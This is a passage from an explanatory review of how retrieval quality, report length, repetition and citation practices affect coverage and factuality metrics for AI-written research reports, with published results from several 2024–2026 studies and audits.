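
Search engines traditionally rank documents by relevance, so the top ten results can all contain the same fact. A coverage measure such as α-nDCG gives less credit for repetition. If *c* higher-ranked documents already contain a fact, or "nugget", the next document to contain it gets a credit of only (1 − α)^*c* for it. The measure also gives less credit overall to documents lower in the ranking.

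Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, tested which kind of measure better predicts nugget coverage in the article. They combined 15 retrieval set-ups with several writing systems, all using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 50 documents. These are the correlations on 19 complex report requests from NeuCLIR, RAGTIME's predecessor:

| Retrieval measure | GPT-Researcher, one query | GPT-Researcher, three queries | Bullet List | LangGraph |
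|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, by topic | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Relevance, by topic | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Coverage, by system | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Relevance, by system | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

In the rows labelled "by topic", each pairing of a request with a retrieval set-up is a separate case, and coverage clearly does best. But these figures mix the effect of better retrieval with differences between requests. If a topic's facts are easy to find and easy to write about, both scores will be high whichever retriever is used.

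Averaging over topics removes this problem but leaves only 15 data points per correlation. Relevance then predicts as well as coverage for both versions of GPT-Researcher. On the simpler questions from TREC's 2024 track, relevance predicts as well as coverage or slightly better for all three writing systems tested. The finding that coverage predicts better than relevance is therefore well supported only for complex requests compared topic by topic.

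The link was also weaker for systems that write their own additional queries. LangGraph, which searches repeatedly to fill gaps, depended least on the retriever. In a test with articles written from videos, the correlation with coverage was negative, between −0.54 and −0.68 for the nugget-based measures. The model probably knew these major news events from training, and all the articles covered 87% to 91% of the facts.

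Developers can train a retriever to favour coverage. Ju, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Coverage*, did so and raised the nugget coverage of the retrieved documents by about 10% without losing relevance. Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026), in *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, reused this training method and then asked whether a further gain in coverage would reach the article. They compared three ways of choosing ten documents from the same 100 candidates:

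- **Ranked** takes the ten documents that the coverage-trained retriever scores highest.
- **Estimated** splits the request into ten sub-questions, predicts which documents answer which, and repeatedly adds the document that answers the most remaining ones.
- **Oracle** selects in the same way but uses the reference nuggets and the record of which documents contain them.

The same 7-billion-parameter model then wrote about twelve sentences from each set, with every document cut to 250 words.

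| Measure | Ranked | Estimated | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuggets in the ten documents | 79.1% | 79.9% | 88.8% |
| Nuggets in the article | 23.9% | 26.6% | 24.7% |
| Share of retrieved nuggets that reached the article | 29.4% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Cited support for factual sentences | 71.5% | 71.1% | 64.2% |

The oracle found nine points more of the nuggets, but the articles written from its set showed none of that gain. No difference between these articles and those from the estimated set remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the table doesn't show that the oracle's articles were worse.

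This seems to contradict *Beyond Relevance*, which used questions from the same TREC track. In that paper, replacing a basic keyword search with a combination of three retrievers raised the share of nuggets in the top 20 documents from 71% to 90%, and the share in GPT-Researcher's articles from 50% to 61%. The CRUX results are similar. Moving from the best practical retriever to the oracle raised the passages' scores by about 44 points and the articles' scores by 15 to 20.

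These results conflict less than they seem to. Tu and colleagues tested a nine-point gain in retrieval on 54 questions. If the usual 30% of the additional nuggets had reached the article, its coverage would have risen by less than three points. Their *p*-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −6 to +2 points for the oracle's effect, which only just excludes a gain of that size. Their writer was also much smaller than Samuel and colleagues' and had a tight length limit. Large improvements in retrieval probably reach the article in part, but small ones are easily lost when the writer already has more facts than it uses.

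A second experiment by Tu and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept the estimated set of documents, asked the writer which ones its first answer had underused, and had it write again. After two rounds, the share of vital nuggets that the article fully conveyed rose from 33.8% to 42.4%. The second draft could be up to eighteen sentences long, but asking for eighteen at the start had brought no gain. Support for factual sentences fell by about four points, which could be due to chance. When they instead gave the writer the text of the missing nuggets, 77% of the retrieved nuggets appeared in the article, but sentence support dropped to 41% because the writer repeated facts that it couldn't match to a document.

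### Who decides what is important

Plain nugget recall treats the opening date of a bridge and the colour of its railings as equal. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, weight the facts instead. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the request (*r*) and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic (*s*). The weight of fact *k* is

*w*ₖ = *α*(*r*ₖ − 1)/4 + *β*(*s*ₖ − 1)/4,

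where *α* and *β* set the balance between the two ratings. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts that the article covers, divided by the total weight of all the facts.

With *α* = *β* = 1, suppose the bridge's opening date and span get 5 on both ratings, and the traffic and toll facts get 3 on both. The four facts the article conveys then have a total weight of 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6. If two of the six missing facts get 5s and the other four get 2s, the missing facts also have a total weight of 6, and weighted recall is 0.50. If another judge rates all the missing facts 5, their total weight is 12, and weighted recall falls to 0.33. The article and its plain recall of 0.4 are the same in both cases.

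The formula may also count much the same judgment twice, because the judge's instructions define salience as importance for answering the query, which is close to the definition of relevance.

Jafari and colleagues found that six models answering from memory covered a few top-ranked facts more reliably than the full list. They also conclude that models do much better on precision, the share of their claims that the evidence supports, than on recall. This holds for two of the three sets of prompts, including the biographies, but on the third, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

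Models also tend to label a larger share of facts vital than people do. On the same topics in Pradeep and colleagues' study, GPT-4o labelled 66% to 70% of its nuggets vital, while human assessors labelled 59% to 61% of theirs that way.

Another approach is to count how many documents mention a fact. When Li and colleagues chose nuggets this way for RAGTIME, the resulting ranking of systems correlated with the ranking from human nuggets at a tau of 0.54, slightly lower than when they chose nuggets at random (0.59). Their best method reached 0.73. It scored each candidate nugget on 19 criteria, such as clarity and fit with the requester's background. It learned how to weigh the criteria from nuggets that people had written, so it was partly imitating human choices.

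Even so, the lists can differ a lot. For a request about the Murchison meteorite, only two of the ten human nuggets had an equivalent on the automatic list, although the others covered similar subjects. Averaging over many topics partly cancels out these differences, but they can determine the score of a single article.

*Insider Knowledge* (2026) points out another risk of letting a language model choose the nuggets, which is that a competent system can reproduce or approximate them. Ten of the RAGTIME runs used Crucible, which plans its reports around nuggets written by a Llama model. When Li and colleagues also used Llama to write the evaluation nuggets, these runs received inflated scores, and the tau with the ranking from human nuggets fell from 0.73 to 0.32. However, the Llama and Claude nuggets both had a tau of 0.51 with the fully human scores, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

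People don't agree on a single list either, because what matters depends on who is asking. An engineer planning repairs to the Harl Bridge would want the traffic figure, while a walker would want to know about the footpath. RAGTIME allows for this by describing the requester, and it pairs eleven of its problem statements with two different backgrounds.

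## How length and repetition change the scores

A longer article can include more nuggets, but each added claim may lack support in the sources. Citation recall and the pool support rate are averages over claims, so repeating claims can also change them. Some of these changes reflect weaker support, while others come only from how claims are counted.

### Longer texts contain a larger share of errors

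*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of length by changing only the requested word count in a prompt. GPT-4o was asked to write, from memory, biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words, and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. An automatic evaluator called BAFE then split each text into atomic facts and compared each fact with a Wikipedia page. If the page didn't support a fact, BAFE ran one Google search. Its verdicts matched the majority of three annotators on 89.3% of 786 facts.

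Factual precision, the share of facts that BAFE could confirm, fell from about 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500. In the descriptions, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. Part of the drop could come from the evaluator, because longer biographies contain more obscure details, which are harder to find on Wikipedia or in a single search even when they are true.

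Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations on the biographies. One was error propagation, in which an early mistake leads to later ones. A fact was slightly more likely to be wrong if the one just before it was wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), but the correlation disappeared for facts further apart. They also planted errors in the opening sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue. Precision for the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original opening.

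Another possibility was that a model becomes less accurate as the preceding text gets longer. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write a 200-word section on each person's career after a section of 100 to 500 words on another topic. The precision of the career section stayed between about 92.3% and 92.8%, however long the earlier section was.

The researchers favor "facts exhaustion" as the explanation: a model starts with the facts it has learned best and turns to less certain ones as the text gets longer. They compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words divided between two. For early life and personal life, precision was 82.5% with one topic per text and 85.4% with two. For early life and career, it rose from 86.0% to 88.3%. These results fit the explanation well, although the researchers had to infer exhaustion from the output because they couldn't inspect GPT-4o's stored knowledge.

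Precision was 97.1% for the opening sentence and 92.0% for the second. Opening sentences usually contain well-known facts, such as the person's occupation, and they make up a larger share of a short biography. Much of the difference in precision between short and long texts may therefore arise within the first few sentences.

### Length in full research reports

Deep research reports are much longer than 500 words. When *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared three products, Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words, ChatGPT's 6,300 and Perplexity's 1,800. These systems write from documents, so they would run out of relevant evidence rather than remembered facts. If running out has the same effect on them, longer reports should have weaker support unless the system also finds more evidence. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, the method with the longest articles also had the least support, but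 the methods differed in other ways too. Searching more doesn't reliably solve this, since *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that citations became less accurate as models searched more.

The newer studies of long reports mostly measure coverage or overall quality. In *ResearchRubrics*, longer reports from Gemini and ChatGPT met more of the criteria that experts had written for each request. The correlations were about 0.20 to 0.28, so length accounted for 4% to 8% of the variation in scores. *DEER* (2025) found almost no correlation between word count and quality across 800 reports. These results are compatible because *DEER* averages ratings on five aspects of quality, and a report can cover more without being better organized or argued.

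Judges may also treat long reports differently. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate reports from four systems. Gemini's reports were the longest, averaging over 9,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the paper suggests that GPT-4o may have marked them down partly because of their length.

One way to control for length is to ask every system for the same amount of text. *DRBench Pro* (2026) reran seven models on 24 tasks with a target of 1,200 words. The models still differed in how much they covered, but some changed places in the ranking. The control was imperfect because some models tended to exceed the target and another tended to fall short. A fixed length also tests something slightly different, since a model has to choose what to leave out.

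### Copying a source

Gao and colleagues showed that a system can get an excellent citation score by copying two sentences, without writing anything itself. They also tested copying the whole top-ranked passage, and the appendix to the ALCE paper compares both copies with ChatGPT's answers to the ASQA questions.

| Answer | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
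| Written by ChatGPT | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 63.0 |
| Whole passage | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| First two sentences | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

(The paper's main results give ChatGPT's precision as 72.5, but either figure is far below the copied answers'.)

The two-sentence copy scored poorly on correctness. The whole-passage copy was nearly as correct as ChatGPT's answer, and only its fluency score was low. The fluency score measures how closely a system's answers resemble human-written ones, and it is sensitive to length. The passages had 100 words, while the human answers averaged 65, so a shortened passage might have avoided a low score.

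ROUGE-L, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference answer, would not have revealed the problem. Gao and colleagues calculated it on ELI5, the set of how and why questions. A copied passage scored 19.1, close to ChatGPT's 20.6 and above LLaMA-13B's 16.2, but it conveyed only 3% of the claims drawn from the reference answers, compared with 12% for ChatGPT.

### Repeating a fact

Repetition works in a similar way. In the bridge article, S7 and S8 repeat the opening date and the span. Deleting them takes nothing from the reader, but it lowers every support measure in this table:

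| Measure | All ten sentences | Without S7 and S8 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 5/10 (50%) | 3/8 (38%) |
| Citation precision | 6/9 (67%) | 4/7 (57%) |
| Pool support rate, documents combined | 7/10 (70%) | 5/8 (63%) |
| Document coverage | 2/5 (40%) | 1/4 (25%) |
| Nugget recall, ignoring citations | 4/10 (40%) | 4/10 (40%) |

More repetition would raise the scores further. Adding *m* well-cited copies of S1 to the full article changes citation recall to (5 + *m*)/(10 + *m*), so 40 copies would bring it to 90%.

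Repetition can even raise nugget recall if nuggets count only when they have good citations. Under RAGTIME's strict rule, S2 gets no credit for the span because one of its two citations is useless, but S8 gets credit because it cites only D1. Deleting S8 would cut the article's RAGTIME nugget coverage from 0.2 to 0.1.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, show how badly repetition can distort factual precision. A biography of Joe Biden that stated ten times that he is human would score 100%. Their method, Core, selects a set of distinct, informative claims before the judge sees them:

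1. Split the text into claims with any existing splitter.
2. Write a few statements that are true of almost any subject of this kind. For a biography, these might be that the person exists, breathes and is famous.
3. Give each claim *c* the weight *w*(*c*) = min_h [−log *P*(*c* | *h*)], where *h* ranges over the trivial statements and a model estimates the probability *P*. A claim that is likely given any one of them gets a low weight.
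4. Choose the set of claims with the largest total weight, subject to two conditions. No chosen claim may entail another, and a minimum share of them must follow from the text they came from.
5. Drop claims that the trivial statements entail, and have the judge check the rest.

For example, if there is a 99% chance that people can cross a given bridge, the claim that they can cross it has a weight of 0.01. If there is a 1% chance that the bridge opened in 1931, the claim that it opened in 1931 has a weight of 4.6. S1 and S7 entail each other, so Core would keep only one of them.

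The weights also affect how finely Core divides a compound claim. Suppose a text says that a coin landed both heads and tails, and the splitter extracts one claim for each outcome and a third for the combination. One outcome must be right, so the text could get credit for guessing both. Core keeps only the combined claim, which is false, so the score is 0.

Jiang and colleagues tested Core by training two models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts. They scored the biographies with FActScore, which checks atomic facts against Wikipedia, and then again with Core added.

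| Biographies | FActScore | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to repeat | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2, a 2019 model with very little factual knowledge, easily outscored Mistral's normal biographies by writing obvious statements. It did much worse with repetition, probably because a model needs at least one correct fact to repeat. In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the correct facts in some biographies, then added filler sentences. With enough filler, the falsified biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but they never outscored the originals when Core was used.

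Core was designed for factual precision, so an evaluator who uses it for citations must also decide whether to score the best-cited copy of a fact, the first copy or all of them. If Core keeps S8 instead of S2, the useless citation to D2 disappears and citation precision stays at 67% instead of falling to 57%. Long reports also require many comparisons. With 500 claims, there are 124,750 pairs to check for entailment, though simple text matching could rule out most of them.

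### Dividing by length

Another correction counts only unique facts and divides by the length of the text. Xi, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *OmniThink*, call this knowledge density. They introduced it after noticing repetition in articles by earlier systems, such as one about AlphaFold that said several times that DeepMind had developed it. The formula is

KD = (1/*L*) Σᵢ *U*(*k*ᵢ),

where *L* is the length of the article and *U*(*k*ᵢ) is 1 if fact *k*ᵢ is unique and 0 if it is a repeat. GPT-4o splits the text into facts and removes the duplicates.

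The bridge article has 11 atomic claims, two of them repeats, which leaves nine unique facts in 67 words, or 13.4 per 100 words. Deleting the repeats, S7 and S8, raises the density to 16.36. The measure therefore corrects for repetition, as intended, but it doesn't check whether a fact has any support, so a writer could raise the density by inventing short facts. Then deleting S10, the false sentence about a second deck, would slightly lower the density, to 16.33.

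Density also favors terse writing. S4, "Ada Moll designed it", has a density of 25 by itself. A sentence that explains how two facts relate may add no new fact, which would lower the score.

In Xi and colleagues' results, OmniThink had the highest density with each of four language models, but its lead was usually small. With GPT-4o, OmniThink scored 22.31, simple retrieval-augmented generation 22.11, and STORM 19.33. The language model affected the scores far more than the method did. With Qwen-Plus, all five methods scored between 10.3 and 11.7.

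Nugget density gives no credit for irrelevant facts because it counts only the nuggets that an article conveys. The bridge article conveys four in 67 words, or 6.0 per 100 words. Deleting S7 and S8 raises this to 7.3, and deleting S10 as well raises it to 8.2. False and irrelevant sentences now lower the score, but so does any useful fact that isn't on the nugget list, such as the designer's name.

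Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report nugget density alongside two measures of how a report uses its length. "Relevant sentences" is the share of sentences that mention any nugget, and "sentence novelty" is the share that add relevant information not already in the report. In the bridge article, six of ten sentences are relevant but only four are novel, because S7 and S8 mention nuggets without adding new relevant information.

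| System | Nugget recall | Relevant sentences | Sentence novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible, basic | 0.584 | 0.805 | 0.247 |
| Crucible, with verification | 0.562 | 0.826 | 0.330 |
| BulletPoints | 0.508 | 0.468 | 0.243 |
| GPT-Researcher | 0.177 | 0.265 | 0.083 |

Crucible writes its own nuggets partly to avoid repetition. Even so, only about three in ten of the basic version's relevant sentences added anything new by this measure, compared with about half of BulletPoints'. This is probably because several of Crucible's nuggets corresponded to a single nugget on the human list. Verification improved novelty and density but slightly lowered recall. However, it used the same prompts as the automatic evaluator, which Dietz and colleagues warn could have inflated the results.

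### F1@K and the price of an error

Density penalizes length, while F1@K gives credit for it up to a limit. Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced the measure in 2024 with LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers. If *S* of an article's *n* claims have support, then

precision *P* = *S*/*n*,

recall *R*_K = min(*S*/*K*, 1),

F1@K = 2*PR*_K/(*P* + *R*_K),

and the score is 0 if *S* is 0. *K* is the number of supported facts that the evaluator considers enough. This recall needs no list of nuggets, because any supported fact counts.

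With *K* = 64, an article with 40 supported claims out of 44 has a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 40/64, or 0.63. Its F1@64 is 0.74. An article with 90 supported claims out of 120 has a precision of only 0.75, but it has full recall, so its F1@64 is 0.86. The longer article wins despite having 30 unsupported claims instead of 4. A different *K* can reverse the result:

| *K* | 40 of 44 supported | 90 of 120 supported |
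|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 128 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The two articles change places between *K* = 49 and *K* = 50.

If *S* is below *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*n* + *K*), and adding text raises the score whenever the share of new claims with support is greater than half the current score. For the shorter article, that threshold is only 37%. If the writer added 24 claims and half of them had no support, F1@64 would still rise from 0.74 to 0.79. Once *S* reaches *K*, the score depends only on precision, so adding text raises it only if the new text is better supported than the existing text.

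A small *K* makes F1@K almost the same as precision for long reports, which can easily contain more than 64 supported claims. A very large *K* rewards text whose claims are mostly wrong. Before seeing the results, the evaluator should choose *K* based on what readers need, or else report scores for several values.

F1@K doesn't remove repeats by itself. The bridge article has 8 supported atomic claims out of 11 when support is counted from the whole pool. With *K* = 10, it scores 0.76, but it would score 0.63 without S7 and S8. Selecting claims with Core first would correct this.

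### Revising a draft to add content

Revision studies show what happens when the same text has to cover more. In *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes questions about a source document and checks which ones a summary answers. The unanswered questions become instructions for revising the summary. The model also compares facts in the summary with the document to produce a consistency score.

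| Summaries of | Coverage before | Coverage after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.549 | 0.767 | 0.820 | 0.875 |
| CNN articles | 0.632 | 0.737 | 0.757 | 0.807 |
| Daily Mail articles | 0.644 | 0.701 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
| arXiv papers | 0.532 | 0.586 | 0.778 | 0.732 |
| PubMed papers | 0.535 | 0.725 | 0.762 | 0.796 |

Coverage rose on all five sets, and consistency fell only for the arXiv papers. That fall could be chance, because the set has just 17 source papers. The gains in coverage are probably overstated, since the same module provides both the feedback and the score. A revision that answers the listed questions will score well even if it omits something those questions don't cover.

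Deep research agents do much worse at revising full reports. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five agents feedback on their drafts. They asked the agents to add one missing point (content feedback), to make changes such as clearer sections (format feedback), or just to reflect and revise. The agents' success rates at making the requested change were mostly above 90%. But after content feedback, an average of 31% of the points that the draft had covered were missing or less complete. After format feedback, which should not have affected the content, the figure was 21%.

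Coverage therefore often fell when the agent was asked to add something. If a draft covers twelve points and the revision adds one but damages four, the reader is worse off. Some of the apparent damage could be the judge marking the same content differently the second time. But one agent damaged only 8.5% of its points after reflecting, so inconsistent judging probably explains only a small part of the 31%.

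The share of cited claims supported by their sources also fell. After content feedback, it fell by 10 to 17 percentage points for OpenAI's agent, depending on the set of questions. It fell most, by 56 to 67 points, when Perplexity's agent reflected on its drafts. In 68% of those cases the new report had no citations, so these larger falls mostly reflect missing citations and are weak evidence that the text became less accurate.

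Chen and colleagues then tried two remedies on 75 questions. One turned the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan, and the other gave the revision to a separate language model with a search tool. The table shows percentage-point changes from the first draft after a request for one missing point.

| Agent and method | Coverage | Support among cited claims | Support among all claims | Points damaged |
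|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, feedback only | −3.7 | −22.2 | −13.9 | 29.6% |
| OpenAI, edit plan | +2.2 | −26.3 | −13.8 | 16.1% |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | +5.1 | −30.4 | −9.4 | 10.7% |
| DR Tulu, feedback only | +0.6 | −4.1 | −4.0 | 25.6% |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | +3.4 | +1.3 | +0.9 | 14.1% |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | +5.8 | −8.4 | −11.3 | 9.5% |

The separate reviser preserved the content best, but support still fell for both agents. With an edit plan, DR Tulu, an open model trained to write research reports, improved slightly on coverage and both support measures. The gains in support are too small to be sure of, but they suggest that adding content doesn't have to weaken the citations.

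Some problems that the agents had fixed returned in later revisions. After three rounds of content feedback, Perplexity's agent satisfied 66% of all the requests it had received, down from 90% after the first round. When agents received several requests at once, they covered more of the missing points and damaged less of the existing content, so users may do better to collect their comments than to send them one by one.

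### A penalty for useless citations

A training reward can encourage citation padding, as Zhu and colleagues' does, or discourage it. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) subtract points for irrelevant citations to stop an agent from citing every document it retrieves. The agents they train search Wikipedia and give short answers.

A language model gives each answer a coverage score from 0 to 1, depending on whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. It also gives a redundancy penalty of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The training signal for an answer is

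*A* = 2*z*(outcome) + 3*z*(coverage) − *z*(redundancy),

where "outcome" is the reward for answering correctly or declining to answer. The function *z* converts each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average for a group of 16 attempts at the same question.

The weights make the penalty fairly mild. An extra citation that raises coverage by one standard deviation is worth adding unless it raises redundancy by more than three standard deviations. The penalty mainly affects citations that contribute nothing, such as D2 for the bridge's span in S2. The main experiments vary the reward for declining to answer, so they don't show how much the redundancy penalty helps. The penalty applies to citations rather than claims, so a similar reward for long reports would need another term to discourage repeated facts like S7 and S8.

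### When the trade-off is real

Adding content lowers the share of supported claims in an article if the new claims are less well supported than the old ones. An evaluator can test this by scoring the new claims separately. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, if the number of facts grew in proportion to length, the extra 400 words in the longest biographies had a precision of about 89.5%, compared with 94.5% for a 100-word biography. The longest biographies would then contain about 4.8 times as many correct facts and 8.6 times as many errors as the 100-word ones. Someone looking for leads to check might accept the extra errors, but someone who planned to publish the text unchecked probably shouldn't.

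If the score changes but the support for each distinct fact doesn't, the trade-off comes from the metric. Suppose the writer of the bridge article replaced S7 and S8 with two new facts. If both had good citations, citation recall would stay at 5/10, although the reader would learn more. If only one did, recall would fall to 4/10. A system that maximizes citation recall therefore gains nothing by replacing a well-cited repetition with new information, and risks a lower score. Counting each distinct fact once removes this incentive. The original article then scores 3/8, which rises to 5/10 if both new facts are well cited and to 4/10 if only one is.

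## What audits of current systems have found

A reader who checks a citation quickly sees whether the link opens and whether the page is about the right subject. *Cited but Not Verified* compares those two checks with the slower one of reading the page for the claim itself. The researchers, who work at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, ran 14 language models as search agents on questions from two public benchmarks. They then asked three things about every citation in the reports:

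1. Does the link return a readable page?
2. Is the page on the same topic as the sentence that cites it?
3. Does the page support the facts in the sentence? A fact fails if the page contradicts it or leaves it out, or if the judge is uncertain.

A program answered the first question and a language model the other two. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the sentence |
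|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open weights) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked, and about 94% of its citations led to a relevant page, but fewer than half led to a page that supported the sentence citing it.

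### Why the three rates diverge

Each test is stricter than the one before. All nine citations in the bridge article lead to real pages about the bridge, so the article would probably score 100% on the first two tests. It scores 4 of 9, or 44%, on the third. The failures include the toll page cited for the traffic figure.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10–20% of claims in AI-written investment reports could not be verified from their citations. One report stated that the UK competition authority closed its investigation of Amazon's marketplace in February 2024, and cited the authority's page on the case. The link works and the page covers the investigation, but its timetable gives the closing date as 3 November.

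By contrast, another report correctly gave $35 billion as the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys, but cited a dead link. The researchers couldn't find the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and concluded that it had never existed. The archive doesn't hold every page, so this is strong evidence but not proof. Whether a link works therefore doesn't show whether the claim is true.

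Some of the gap in the table comes from the scoring rules. *Cited but Not Verified* tests each page separately, so both toll pages fail for S5. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the citation may not have been meant to cover. The relevance judge read at most 5,000 characters of each page. The paper doesn't specify a limit for the support judge, but if it had the same one, it would have missed evidence further down. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand and adjusted the judge, but don't report how often it agreed with them afterwards.

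These rules make it risky to compare the results with those of other audits. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, which supplied some of the same questions, ranged from 78% for OpenAI's product to 94% for Claude with search. It also reports that the best system reached only 65% for citation quality on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity. The three benchmarks differ in how they define a claim, who judges it, and whether they test a finished product or a model in somebody else's agent, so the scores don't show that citations got worse between the older benchmark and the newer ones.

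Comparisons within the table are safer, though the paper gives no margins of error. It states that the models answered 130 questions, but the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report always fits a sample of 30. Pixtral Large's 16.7%, for example, is 5 of 30 but not a whole number out of 130. Newer models didn't reliably score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 below GPT-5.2. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and the table doesn't show how well those perform. The clinical study of quoted evidence included Claude Opus 5, but it gave the models the guideline text, so it didn't test searching.

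The researchers also argue that providers whose models cite more are less accurate, but the evidence for this is thin. They place Google's models between OpenAI's and Anthropic's on accuracy, but the two Gemini models average 47% and the four OpenAI models average 50%.

### More searching, less support

A second experiment varied how many tool calls, such as searches, a model could make before writing. The figures are the share of citations whose page supported the sentence:

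| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every search depth, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant, so the models kept finding suitable pages but got worse at matching claims to them as they searched more. The researchers attribute this to information overload. They may be right, but a model limited to two searches probably also writes a shorter report with easier claims, and the experiment didn't control for report length or claim difficulty.

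The samples also look small. For Opus with ten calls, the published rates for links, relevance and support match 36, 36 and 29 out of 39 citations, which could all come from one or two reports. The fall is large enough in both models that it's probably real, but its exact size and GPT-5.4's sudden drop at 150 calls are much less certain.

### Citations in Chinese legal reports

A lawyer needs to know more than whether a source exists and is relevant. *LegalCiteTrust* covers 72 research tasks in Chinese law and scores each citation from 0 to 1 on three points. Examples from the tested systems show how each can fail:

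- **Existence.** A report cited a "Public Data Management Regulation", which sounds official but matched no law or regulation that the evaluators could find.
- **Fidelity.** A report cited a real appeal judgment and stated that the court had treated a transfer of land rights as a gift. One of the parties had argued this, and the court rejected it.
- **Applicability.** A report claimed that gifts of property in a divorce agreement can't be revoked under the ordinary rule, and cited Article 186 of the Contract Law. The article is real, but it contains the ordinary rule and no exception for divorce.

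The second citation would pass a check that the judgment exists, and might pass a check that it concerns gifts and land, even though a reader would be led to believe the opposite of what the court decided.

The evaluators multiply the three scores for each citation and average the products over a report, which gives its Trust score:

Trust = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *E*ᵢ*F*ᵢ*A*ᵢ.

A citation that scores 0 on any of the three therefore contributes nothing. The table shows the average Trust over all 72 reports and the total number of laws and cases each system cited.

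| System | Kind | Citations | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farui | legal product | 360 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | model without search | 176 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek | model without search | 609 | 0.81 |
| Deli DR | deep research | 819 | 0.81 |
| Deli LegalAI | legal product | 572 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | model without search | 841 | 0.77 |
| Qwen DR | deep research | 1,381 | 0.72 |

Farui's first place for Trust is misleading because a report with no countable citations automatically gets a Trust of 1, and every report has equal weight, however many citations it contains. When each citation has equal weight instead, Farui averages 0.66 for existence alone, and its Trust can't be higher than that because the other two scores can only lower the product. The published averages for the other six systems imply a Trust of at least 0.71 each on the same basis, so Farui would drop from first to last. The evaluators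 also score how much of the task a report covers and how much legal authority it offers, and Farui is far behind on both.

Missing judgments also count as 1, which inflates the separate scores for fidelity and applicability. GPT-5 cited only one court case in 72 reports, and the evaluators couldn't find it, yet GPT-5 has perfect scores for both.

Systems that cited more tended to have lower Trust, with a rank correlation of −0.92. This is based on only nine set-ups, four of them versions of the same Qwen model. It excludes Farui, though including it hardly changes the correlation. A test on that Qwen model is more informative. Giving it a tool for searching laws raised Trust slightly, from 0.77 to 0.80. Adding a tool for searching court cases increased the number of cases cited from 2 to 146 and lowered Trust to 0.74. Cases are harder to cite well than statutes because the writer has to get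 the facts and reasoning right as well as the name.

The evaluators then had a model revise the reports that had used both tools. With feedback only on which citations didn't exist, Trust rose from 0.74 to 0.81. With all three judgments, Trust rose to 0.89, and citations fell from 995 to 822. The same procedure produced both the feedback and the final score, so the gain is probably overstated. Even so, removing only the nonexistent sources left the remaining cases no more faithful than before, which suggests that checking whether sources exist isn't enough.

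### Google's AI Overviews

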